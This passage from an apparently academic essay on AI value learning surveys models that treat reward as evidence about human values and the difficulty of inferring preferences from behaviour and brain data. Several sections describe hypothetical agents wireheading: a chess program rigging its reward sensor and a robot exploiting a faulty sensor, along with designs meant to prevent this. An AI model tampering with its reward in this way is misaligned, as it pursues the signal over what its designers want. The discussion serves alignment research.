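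Worley describes his work on the model as a bet that neuroscience will confirm the constructive account. The bet is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) argued that because a failure could be catastrophic, it is better to neglect an approach that would have worked than to pursue one that unexpectedly fails, so researchers should make as few assumptions as they can. By that rule, nobody should build an AI on the valence model until neuroscientists have found something like α in a brain.

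## Reward as evidence about values

Under Worley's definition, the pleasure of heroin counts towards a person's values as any other valence does. A rival approach treats reward as evidence about values, which are distinct from reward. Pleasure is then like an instrument reading, which a person can disregard if they know a drug has disturbed the instrument. Researchers have developed this idea into formal models of both artificial agents and people.

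### An agent that learns its goal from reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, set out to prevent wireheading, in which an agent raises its reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal normally indicates. In their example, a chess program receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. An ordinary reinforcement learner, if intelligent enough, could tamper with its reward sensor to make it always report 1.

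Their alternative, value reinforcement learning, separates the true reward from the observed one. A judge with utility function u* looks at the state s and issues the reward u*(s). The program does not know u* and sees only the reward r that its sensor reports. It starts with a prior C(u), which gives each candidate utility function a probability, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

C(u | s, r) ∝ C(u) × [u(s) = r].

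The bracket is 1 if u assigns the state exactly the observed reward and is 0 otherwise, so the program rules out every utility function that conflicts with the reward.

Updating alone does not prevent wireheading. Suppose the program considers two utility functions, and gives u₁, the true one, a probability of 2/3:

| | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ (losing is bad), probability 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
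| u₂ (losing is good), probability 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the program loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1, it will rule out u₁, become certain of u₂ and rate the lost position at 1. The neutral position is worth only 0, so the program will choose to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that such a program always makes the same choices as an ordinary reinforcement learner, because every utility function still possible after the update assigns the state the value r, making the program's expected utility equal to the reward its sensor reports.

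They therefore restrict its actions. The program can predict its reward in two ways: B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r in state s, tampering included, and C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the utility functions that assign r to s. The program may take an action only if, for every state the action might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

In the lost position, the prior assigns probability 2/3 to −1 and 1/3 to 1, but a rigged sensor would always report 1. The rule therefore forbids losing with a rigged sensor, without the designers having to list the actions that count as tampering. Losing with an unrigged sensor is allowed, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

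Under this rule, the value of an action a reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

where the sum runs over all states and utility functions. The observed reward has dropped out, so the program gains nothing by manipulating it. But it can still learn from rewards. Deciding to look in the fridge should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, though seeing the milk should.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states. The ordinary learner always chose a state in which the sensor falsely showed the maximum reward, while the restricted agent mostly had only states with accurate sensors to choose from. The restricted agent worked out its prior from two states where the experimenters guaranteed that the sensor was accurate.

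The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that the two predictions agree wherever the sensor is honest and that at least one action satisfies the rule. To show that the program will also learn the true utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor stays honest unless the program deliberately tampers with it. This assumption is necessary because the rule compares only probabilities. If u₁ and u₂ were equally likely, the rule would allow a sensor that swapped 1 and −1, and the program would learn the opposite of the truth.

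A further difficulty, which matters more for people, is that no observation can count against a utility function that assigns every state whatever reward the agent observes there, however that reward came about. As long as the sensor is accurate, the true utility function also fits every observation, so the evidence never changes the relative odds the designers gave the two. The human equivalent is the hypothesis that a person values pleasure for its own sake. Treating reward as evidence does not refute this hypothesis, and only a low prior keeps it from mattering.

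### How people might learn what they want

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed that people learn about their values in much the same way, and later credited Everitt and Hutter with an idealised version of the model. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) starts from everyday remarks in which people report that they were wrong about their own values. They say, for example, that they thought they wanted something but found it "pretty meh" when they tried it, or that an old ambition was only a "social script". A simple reinforcement learner changes its behaviour after a disappointing reward, but it has no beliefs about its own values.

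If people learn about their values, they need evidence. Facts about the world do not seem to provide it, because an agent could pursue any values whatever the world is like. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward bridges this gap because the brain treats a reward as evidence about the person's values and updates on it as it would on evidence about the weather.

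Reward, however, supports at most the conclusion "I value this", which is a fact about a person. Concluding that she ought to pursue it, or that an AI ought to help her, requires the further premise that her values are worth pursuing. Wentworth has since argued that human values and goodness are different.

The everyday remarks are also weaker evidence than they seem. One reader pointed out that people say they used to care deeply about something and no longer do, which describes a change in their values rather than a mistake about them. Another argued that someone who tries a thing and is disappointed has learned about the thing, not about their own values. For example, a woman who expected to enjoy practising law but doesn't may have wanted interesting work all along and been wrong about what lawyers do. Ordinary decision theory already covers her case by treating her values as fixed and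 the outcomes as uncertain.

### Disgust at a plate of ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the model with escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner enjoys the taste and concludes that the dish is good. Then he learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how good the dish is. When he hears that they are very healthy, he raises his estimate again without any reward signal, because he already values health. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, so the disgust is only weak evidence about his values, and he partly reverses the earlier reduction.

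Wentworth and Lorell give no probabilities, but the last step is easy to work through. Suppose the diner starts out 50% sure that he values the dish, and would feel disgust with a probability of 0.2 if he did and 0.8 if he didn't. After feeling disgust, his belief falls to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

If he also has an inborn aversion to insects that causes disgust 90% of the time, whatever he values, then he avoids disgust only when neither cause produces it. The probability of disgust is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92 if he values the dish and 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98 if he doesn't.

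| | Disgust if he values the dish | Disgust if he doesn't | Belief after disgust | Belief after no disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inborn aversion | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Inborn aversion | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

Statisticians call this explaining away. Wet pavement suggests rain, but much less so if you know the sprinklers were on. Similarly, the aversion makes disgust almost worthless as evidence, though a meal eaten without disgust is as informative as before.

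One reader asked how the diner knows that his inborn reactions are not themselves values. The calculation depends on the answer, because if he values not eating insects, his disgust is evidence of that value and has not been explained away.

Ignoring all inborn reactions would also discard too much. His pleasure in the taste presumably came from an inborn response to nourishing food, yet the model counts it as evidence. On Byrnes's account, innate drives supply all the corrections from which people learn what they like, so ignoring inborn reactions would leave them with no evidence. The model needs a way to distinguish inborn reactions that reflect values from those that merely interfere.

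The same problem arises with an example from the comments, a man who enjoys hurting people but does not want to. Wentworth and Lorell replied that he can attribute the pleasure to an inborn response and so lower his estimate of how much he values hurting people. Most readers will approve of this result, but a man who enjoys comforting people could reason the same way and conclude that he might not value kindness.

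### Compressing the reward stream

If reward is evidence about values, there should be something for it to be evidence of. Wentworth and Lorell address this in a second post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024). They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still discover a scratch on it and correctly predict that the scratch will be there later. The object is real in the limited sense that describing one object seen from many angles is far easier than describing every picture separately.

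Wentworth and Lorell hold that a person's values are real to the extent that a single consistent valuation compactly describes her brain's reward signals. They stress that this is an empirical claim, and that sceptics about values are right if reward signals do not compress well in this way.

If a woman's reward was good on half of 1,000 occasions and bad on the other half, listing the rewards one by one takes 1,000 bits. A valuation that predicts most of them can shorten the description, but the description must then include both the valuation and its mistakes. If the valuation is right 90% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 469 bits, so it shortens the description only if it can be stated in fewer than about 531 bits.

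| Description | Bits for the rules | Bits for the corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One valuation, right 90% of the time | 200 | 469 | 669 |
| Two valuations, one for when she is hungry and one for when she is not, right 97% of the time | 400 | 194 | 594 |
| One complicated valuation, right 90% of the time | 600 | 469 | 1,069 |

If the complicated valuation were the best available, the claim would be false of this woman, because the plain list is shorter. If the two valuations did best, she would have two sets of values and switch between them depending on when she had eaten. So for the claim to hold, a single valuation has to beat both the plain list and any description that uses several valuations or none, such as a list of separate drives.

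*AI Alignment and Human Reward* notes that, on a widely accepted view, people learn values through several systems. If these systems use different reward functions, nobody has a unique one. Hayden and Niv's doubts about a common currency for value suggest a similar problem.

Wentworth and Lorell report no test of their claim. A test would require a long record of one person's reward signals and the circumstances in which they occurred. The experimenters would first have to decide which signals count as reward, since dopamine responses and happiness ratings, for example, might compress into different valuations.

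Even a successful test might not identify what people ordinarily call values. The shortest description of a reward stream could just describe the circuits that produce it, including their responses to both sugar and heroin. Wentworth and Lorell want to exclude the response to heroin, arguing that people know drugs interfere with reward. They compare this to seeing half a television screen turn blue. Viewers conclude that the television is faulty, not that the object on screen has become a blue square, because they know how televisions fail.

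The shortest description would then have two parts, a valuation and a list of known faults. But the statement "heroin produces a large reward" is about equally long in either part, so compression does not determine whether a person values heroin or heroin disturbs the signal.

### Is a "hacked" reward an error?

Byrnes raised a related objection in the comments on the second post. Some people who take a drug say it hacks their reward system, while others say they like it and think it is great. In Byrnes's view, the first group dislike the thought of themselves pursuing the drug, and the second group like that thought. If so, calling a reward "hacked" is part of how people describe themselves rather than the discovery of a fault.

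He illustrates this with a man whose allergy pill makes him more and more tired. At first the man sees the tiredness as an obstacle to his work. Later he gives up on work and his resolutions, and just wants to sleep. The pill has the same effect throughout, but at some point he stops treating the tiredness as external and adopts it as what he wants.

The reply was that the model can accommodate this, because the drug and the thought of pursuing it produce different rewards and a person would assign them separate values. This is a fair answer to Byrnes's psychology, but it requires dropping the claim that people can recognise the drug's reward as false data. The person then has one value for the drug and another against pursuing it, and the model does not specify which should prevail.

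A reader of the first post gave an example in which two accounts of a person's values fit every possible observation equally well. Someone who loves singing finds it meaningless while ill. The illness may have disturbed her reward signals, or what she values may be singing while healthy. The reader thinks that real disagreements have this form, including the one over Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people a life of perfect but illusory experiences. Some people are horrified by the machine, while others would enter it if they could forget having done so.

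Wentworth and Lorell's side answered that useful quantities are often impossible to determine completely. For example, physicists can estimate the temperature of a gas from the speeds of its particles, but they would remain slightly uncertain even if they knew every speed. On this account, two people with the same rewards but different views of the machine would have different priors, somehow contained in their physiology.

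With more particles, the physicists' uncertainty about temperature shrinks until their priors hardly matter. But if two accounts of the singer predict exactly the same observations, more data never changes their relative probabilities under Bayes' rule. Someone who starts out 80% sure that her illness is disturbing the signal will still be 80% sure after a lifetime of data, and an AI would be in the same position, however intelligent it was.

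### Changed values and changed beliefs

Wentworth and Lorell also use compression to distinguish a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. They suggest that pregnancy and ageing alter people's rewards consistently over a long period. The shortest description of those rewards then uses one set of values before the change and another after it, so the person's values have changed. A man who thinks he values power may be surprised to feel squeamish about trampling on others to get it. If he would have felt just as squeamish at any earlier time, he has only learned something about his values.

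The salt-deprived rats are a test case for this distinction. A commenter on the second post argued that if values are whatever the rewards show, the rats must have gone from disvaluing salt to valuing it, and that it is more illuminating to say they valued bodily balance throughout. The reply was to accept whichever description is shorter. For the rats, this favours the commenter's description, because a formula like Keramati and Gutkin's covers both days and predicts how rewarding salt will be at any level of deprivation.

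The criterion's implications for people are much less clear. Someone could describe a new mother as always having valued whatever suits her stage of life, in which case her values, like the rats', never changed. Whether this description is shorter than one with two valuations depends on whether a simple formula relates stages of life to rewards, and nobody has such a formula.

The example of the ambitious man has a different weakness. The claim that he would have been squeamish earlier is about situations he never faced, so there are no rewards from them to compare. Many valuations fit the rewards he did receive but differ about these situations. One reader therefore saw no need for a hidden value that stayed the same while a teenager grew up, and compared growing up to wine maturing in a barrel, since the wine does not become something it had been all along.

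Another reader asked about a person who moves to a new community and, a few years later, finds that he has adopted its political opinions. He may have discovered what he always valued, or the community may have changed him. If an AI had talked him into these opinions instead, it would have helped him understand himself in the first case and manipulated him in the second. His rewards after the conversation could look the same in both cases.

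### Choosing one's own rewards

Values can also influence which rewards a person receives. A reader imagined someone whose brain has lost all its reward signals, so nothing excites or disgusts her. She could use a device that programs rewards to restore her excitement at solving problems and her disgust at eating insects. But she would learn nothing about her values from these rewards, because she chose them herself. The reader concluded that values must depend on more than the reward stream.

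Wentworth and Lorell's side replied by comparing her to a messaging service that loses its database and restores it from temporary copies. The database is still the normal source of truth, even though the copies were useful on one occasion. Similarly, her brain still contains estimates of value from before the loss. They added that a mind that had never had values or rewards would have no reason to choose one set of rewards over another.

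This works if she restores her old responses exactly, but she might decide to leave out her envy. The copies contain the envy, so she must be basing that decision on something other than the copies. The reply treated such editing as a separate question, but people edit their responses without any device. For example, a reluctant runner might listen to music she loves until she looks forward to the run.

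If Everitt and Hutter's rule applied to her, it would allow her to restore the old signals, because they would match her expectations, but not to remove the envy. An AI that enforced this rule on people's behalf would refuse to help someone overcome a fear of flying unless it had already classified the fear as a fault in the signal.

### What the likelihood assumes

De Font-Reaulx (2026) gives the most recent academic version of the view in *Evidentialism about Reward* and makes its assumptions explicit. He argues that reward in reinforcement learning must both update the learner's estimates and be what the learner aims at. He thinks no single thing does both in people. Inborn signals are simple enough to drive learning, but if people aimed at them, science and love would only be means to stimulation. Acquired goals, as in Juechems and Summerfield's theory, are more plausible aims, but acquiring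 a goal is a kind of learning, which already requires an aim.

De Font-Reaulx therefore separates the signal from a hidden quantity that he calls basic value. The brain uses the signal to estimate basic value, much as it uses light on the retina to estimate distance. An artificially produced reward is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. Other information can also correct the estimate, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. An agent built this way would have little reason to wirehead, because it would only be misleading itself. It would also have reason to avoid irreversible actions, since later evidence might show that it had misjudged what was valuable.

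In the formal model, a hidden parameter θ determines basic value. The agent's estimates converge on the true θ if its model is well specified and its evidence is not systematically misleading. In De Font-Reaulx's example of failure, basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, so the agent will not converge on healthy eating however long it learns.

But the example works only because he has specified that basic value is healthy eating. If it were sweetness, the same signal would be accurate. For a real person, something would have to determine which it is. He denies that his view requires objective values, since basic value is defined by its role in motivation, and a person could organise their life around holiness even if nothing were holy. That may explain the person's behaviour, but it doesn't help with convergence. If nothing makes one estimate of holiness more accurate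 than another, no signal about holiness can be misleading or reliable.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem about artificial agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward in any way. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, every hypothesis about the true reward and its distortion has a counterpart that replaces each true reward x with 1 − x and reverses the distortion to match, so both hypotheses predict exactly the same observations.

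Suppose a household robot receives the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. It cannot tell whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is genuine, or the other way round. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true reward from the start. They prove that, in the worst case, every agent's regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They conclude that designers have to state how observed reward relates to true reward, for instance by guaranteeing that the reward in certain states is undistorted.

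In the ant larvae example, this statement is the likelihood, the pair of numbers 0.2 and 0.8. If they were swapped, disgust would make the diner more confident that he values the dish, with a probability of 0.8. The swapped numbers seem absurd, but his disgust alone does not rule them out.

The robot's likelihood is a factual matter, because its designers want a clean house and can check whether the sensor's reports match what they want. Nobody can check the diner's disgust against his true values, because on this account people can observe their values only through reward. Anyone who says that his disgust is usually accurate, or that an inborn aversion explains it away, is deciding which of his reactions should count. The diner's likelihood therefore contains a normative assumption, though it appears in the calculation as a fact about probabilities.

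Wentworth and Lorell could reply that the assumption is the diner's, because his brain already has some rule for interpreting its rewards. If neuroscientists found that rule, an AI could copy it without adding an assumption of its own. But, as with Worley's rule for combining valences, the AI's designers would still have to decide that the brain's rule is the right one to follow. This decision may well be reasonable, and it is probably better than letting the designers interpret the diner's rewards for him, but no reward signal can justify it.

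The choice matters more in the case of a man who has left his church and still feels guilty every Sunday morning than it does in the larvae example. An AI that attributed the guilt to his upbringing would help him ignore it, while one that took it as evidence of what he values might encourage him to go back.

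## Inferring the model from behaviour and from the brain

To use any of these models, an AI would have to estimate the model's rewards, valences or weights for a real person, usually from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning programs infer people's reward functions from what they do. Most of these programs assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors.

That assumption fails when someone repeatedly makes the same mistake. Suppose a program assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e^reward. If a smoker who wants to quit lights a cigarette on 90 of 100 occasions, the program will infer that smoking is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than not smoking. Random error could explain a few lapses but not 90. To infer what she wants, the program needs a model of the mistakes she tends to make.

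### One choice, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine how much depends on this knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes her biases. The person's policy π specifies what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if p(R) = π.

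Suppose a woman at a lunch counter takes the cake and leaves the salad.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad |
|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Takes cake out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the highest reward, but adds 2 for food that looks and smells good, as only the cake does | 0 | 1 |

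All four rows predict that she chooses the cake. An AI would serve her cake if it believed the first row, and salad if it believed the second or fourth. If the third is right, she doesn't care which she gets.

Watching more lunches does not resolve the ambiguity. For any policy, an observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and a perfectly rational planner with that reward would act exactly as she does. So would a planner that minimises the negative of that reward, or one that ignores rewards and copies her policy. The ambiguity therefore remains even if the AI knows her policy completely, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. But if the AI knew that she was rational, watching her in enough different environments would determine her rewards up to their scale and zero point.

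The theorem about the household robot with the wet sensor also applies here. Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half of the greatest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One way to make this exact is to measure the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference favours the wrong explanations:

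1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can compute the policy by applying one to the other. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into a habit with no reward, or into a perfectly rational or perfectly anti-rational planner with a matching reward. These three pairs are thus about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A pair that agrees with ordinary human judgement must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. It is probably longer.

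Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, the habit adds 100 bits, and a sensible account of her biases adds 50,000. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis. The habit starts out 2^49,900 times as probable as the sensible account, and observations cannot change this ratio because both predict the same behaviour.

The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture supported by good evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of human bias has to include such details. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an opposing argument, so a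 sensible account contains choices that the policy does not determine.

Even if the conjecture is false, any account of a person, however sensible, still has a reversed counterpart, with reward −R and a planner that seeks the lowest reward. The two accounts are about equally long, so an AI cannot use simplicity to tell whether the person loves her children or hates them.

Simplicity may help an AI find the right mechanism without showing which part of it to call reward. Explanations in terms of goals are often very short. When two football teams change ends at half-time, "each team wants to score in the other's goal" covers both halves, while a list of movements would have to start again. But the habit planner can contain that short explanation in its code while the reward function stays at zero. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve this problem. Requiring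 the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does not solve it either, because many arbitrary ways of dividing the policy between them would still qualify.

Yet people judge one another's mistakes every day, and often agree. When a man sets an alarm and sleeps through it, nearly everyone concludes that he wanted to wake up. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they fail to get it. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let an AI infer the rest.

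### Looking inside the mechanism

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and examining their brains might reveal the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one possible pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat hers, but he is betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the round. She may want the money and think she has probably won, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think he has the winning pair.

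Now suppose Alice is a program that anyone can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A reader can conclude that the first version wants money and the second wants Bob only by trusting that the variable labelled "probability of winning" really is that probability, and nothing in a brain has such a label.

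Neuroscientists work out what a signal means by finding its causes and effects. Suppose they find two signals in the brain of the woman at the lunch counter. Signal A reflects how she will feel in the afternoon and is 1 higher for salad. Signal B reflects how food looks and smells and is 2 higher for cake. When they suppress B, she takes the salad. This shows that she was not acting from a fixed habit that ignores both signals.

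The researchers still have to decide whether B belongs to her reward function, in which case she wants the cake, or to her planner, in which case it is a bias that keeps her from the salad she wants. Both descriptions refer to the same neurons and predict the same result for every further experiment. The anti-rational explanation also remains possible, since someone could relabel both signals as measures of badness and say that her brain seeks out the worst option. Hardly anyone would accept that description, so excluding it takes only a modest assumption. The assumption about B is much more controversial, because dieters and non-dieters may disagree about it.

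The example helps assess the exchange about heroin in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*. The commenter argued that learned preferences, such as refusing the drug, still have to be interpreted because they depend on the environment as well as on valence. For instance, people once behaved as if they wanted nourishing food, and now behave as if they want tasty food. Worley replied with the hope that a detailed model of the brain would allow "smaller" normative assumptions. Suppressing B supports this hope, because it ruled out one explanation without assuming anything about what is good for the woman. But the commenter's point also stands. A record of valence could explain how someone learned to refuse heroin, but an AI would still have to decide whether the refusal or the signal that trained it expresses what that person values.

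More detailed data could make the problem harder. A program that has to predict every neuron might model the brain as electrical currents, with nothing in the model that corresponds to a preference. Preferences may also be something that observers infer from the whole system, like the average height of a crowd, which can't be found in any one member.

### Whether a reward function is the right thing to look for

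In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks what an AI should look for when inferring human values. People value things through their choices, their desires and beliefs about what is good, the values their brains learn for actions, and their inborn responses. Butlin uses "reward function" only for a person's innate disposition to treat some stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. It covers food, injury and some kinds of social contact, but not ice cream, books or a particular friend, because people have to learn to value those.

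He tests any target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person, judged against goods that philosophers have proposed, including happiness, friendship, knowledge and achievement. Reward functions do better on this test than one might expect. A high-reward life would contain plenty of food and little suffering, and it would also contain friends if social reward requires real relationships. Knowledge and achievement seem more likely to be missing. But some researchers hold that progress in learning is itself rewarding, in which case a high-reward life would include acquiring knowledge and skills.

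Butlin gives three reasons for pessimism:

- It is unclear where the agent ends and its environment begins. In reinforcement learning, reward reaches the agent from outside, but an animal's brain has to generate its own reward signals from what it perceives. Andrew Barto, a founder of the field, has therefore argued that the agent of the theory corresponds to something inside the mind, with the rest of the organism as part of its environment. On that view, direct brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life.
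- The relation between pleasure and reward is uncertain. If pleasure is reward, a life of pleasant illusions in Nozick's experience machine would score very highly. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, it might not.
- People may have several reward functions, as noted earlier, or none. If Juechems and Summerfield are right that people pursue set points, the framework of reinforcement learning may not describe human choice at all.

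The first two reasons raise the same difficulty as signal B. A scanner could record identical activity in a woman laughing with a friend and in another woman with an electrode in her brain. Both receive the same reward if researchers define reward as the activity, but not if they define it as the event that normally causes the activity. The third reason raises a factual question that better experiments might answer.

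Butlin's definition also implies that an AI that aimed only at innate reward would have no reason to preserve an old friendship if a new one were equally rewarding, since reward functions do not include particular friends. Most people would object because of learned values that this target leaves out.

### Using the body as a reference point

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, accept that behaviour alone cannot reveal values, because it also depends on beliefs. Their "affectivist" approach uses the body as a fixed reference. They recommend that AI systems model how people's feelings form and which bodily facts those feelings respond to.

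Their hypothesis begins with taxis, the movement of simple animals towards or away from things such as food or heat. They suggest that valence first evolved to steer such movement, and that brains later used the same method to steer the body's internal condition. An animal moves over a landscape whose height at each point z is γ(z), the concentration of what attracts it, weighted by its present needs. The valence signal is

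r = d/dt ln γ(z),

the rate at which the logarithm of the height changes as the animal moves. If the smell of food doubles from 1 unit to 2 in a second, the average signal is ln 2, or about 0.69 per second. Doubling from 10 to 20 gives the same result, and falling from 2 to 1 gives −0.69. An animal that rests at the best spot receives 0, so an AI would need to know the landscape and not just the signal.

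Sennesh and Ramstead discuss the model for one animal, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its neurons, and some of its sensory neurons seem to respond to relative changes. The worm can link cues that occur together, but it hardly learns that one cue predicts a later one. Its movements therefore depend on what it senses now, and researchers do not need to infer its beliefs about the future.

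This makes the worm convenient to study, but it avoids the ambiguity without resolving it. The paper suggests only that bodily data "may" help overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Researchers still have to assume that the worm climbs the landscape competently, because a worm that approaches salt might be trying and failing to escape from it. That assumption is reasonable for a worm but less so for people, who regularly act against their own interests.

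One of the paper's examples suggests that bodily data would not be enough for people. Someone may experience a racing heart as romantic attraction, which they welcome, or as the effect of exercise, which they may not welcome, depending on what they believe. The measurement is the same in both cases, so an AI would again need to know what the person believes.

Sennesh and Ramstead report no new experiment or simulation. They leave it to future work to test the model in simple organisms and then to add learning over time, imagination and an understanding of other minds. Those additions would bring back most of the difficulties that studying the worm avoids.

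### The concepts behind a choice

Besides a person's beliefs, an observer also has to know how she simplifies the world when she plans. A pedestrian who stands in a bicycle lane may not have noticed that it is one, and an AI that overlooked this might infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied such mistakes with simulated mazes. Their program infers both a person's rewards and the simplified map she is using, whereas a standard program infers only her rewards and assumes that she plans with an accurate map.

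In their illustration, another Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. In some mazes she can reach the bakery only by walking through unlocked buildings, which she may mistake for solid obstacles. Suppose she goes to the bakery in the one maze where an open street leads to it and to the restaurant in the other two, and that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both.

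| Alice prefers | Notices unlocked buildings | Probability of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A program that assumes she notices the unlocked buildings compares only 0.009 with 0.081, and gives a 90% probability that she prefers the restaurant. A program that considers all four rows, and starts by treating them as equally likely, gives an 83% probability that she prefers the bakery. Simulations by Rane and colleagues showed the same pattern. In this hard case, the standard program gave a high probability to the wrong preference and the joint program was right, while both did well in the easier cases.

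They also showed the routes to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% inferred the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated more closely with the joint program's answers (0.97) than with the standard program's (0.76), though four cases are very few for a correlation.

The experiment shows convincingly that ignoring concepts can reverse an inference about values, but it shows less about how an AI could discover those concepts. The programmers supplied the only two maps the program considered, and the instructions told participants that people might overlook the openings and would always choose their favourite goal if it seemed accessible. The second point is a normative assumption, and it removes most of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have far more features than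 their mazes.

The joint program also represents concepts and rewards separately. It would treat Hamza, who groups windows by glazing although he cares about birds, as having the right values but poor concepts. Aronowitz suspects that Hamza's concepts partly express his values, a possibility the program cannot represent.

Other researchers, including Nardine Osman and Mark d'Inverno, build formal models around named values such as fairness. Unlike the data from a brain scan, these values are labelled from the start, so people can read and dispute the labels. But someone has to specify what each name means in each domain. Fairness might mean following the order of a waiting list in public housing and getting equal attention from the teacher in a classroom. Neither definition follows from the word, so the designers have to choose one openly. In a model based on signals, the same kind of decision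 can be hidden in how the data is interpreted.

### Would a small number of dimensions help?

Even with the right assumptions, an AI might need more data than anyone can provide to learn human values. Zarncke (2026), in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that these values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation into a small number of channels in the brain. If so, we would expect the compression to make values seem inconsistent, and the inconsistency may be a good sign that they can be learned.

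The argument relies on a formula that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. An AI observes m independent demonstrations by an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of k known features. To perform nearly as well as the expert, it is enough that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where ε is the tolerated loss, δ the accepted chance of failure and γ the discount factor. Zarncke sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives roughly these numbers:

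| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| γ = 0.99 (about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Zarncke concludes that learning complex values is hopeless if it takes at least 20 billion demonstrations, but might be feasible if that number were reduced by a factor of about 200. This treats the number given by the formula as a requirement, when the formula shows only that this many demonstrations are sufficient, and fewer might be enough. If the formula's numbers were requirements, they would also count against learning simple values, because a person who lives to eighty has only about 29,000 days in which to demonstrate anything.

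The formula also assumes away the problems described above. The AI already knows the features, which are the concepts that Rane and colleagues' program had to infer. It only has to match the expert's performance, not recover the expert's reward function, and matching a smoker's performance would mean reproducing the smoking. Having few dimensions does not resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward either. Even if the only dimension is cake versus salad, observing more lunches cannot determine which one the person values more.

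Some of the evidence for few dimensions comes from language models. Zarncke cites a study in which four components, accounting for about 15% of the total variance, reproduced nearly the whole effect of training a model on human preferences. A commenter added that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it behaves badly across many unrelated subjects. Another commenter replied that such a direction works only because the model already has a concept of goodness. By the same argument, a model may have a single direction for elephants, but one number would not be enough to explain elephants to an alien. The same commenter pointed out that simple reward circuits can produce complicated values because the brain also learns from a lifetime of complicated experience. This objection fits the earlier accounts of learning, in which culture and memory supply much of the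 content of people's values.

Zarncke is confident of the direction of the argument but not of the numbers, and proposes a test in which people compare pairs of options and researchers measure how well their answers predict later ones. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. An AI could then learn to predict a person's answers from a short interview. But a smoker might consistently answer that she would rather not smoke and still smoke, and the AI would have to decide whether her answers or her behaviour better reflected her values.

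## Conflicting values, reflection and several people

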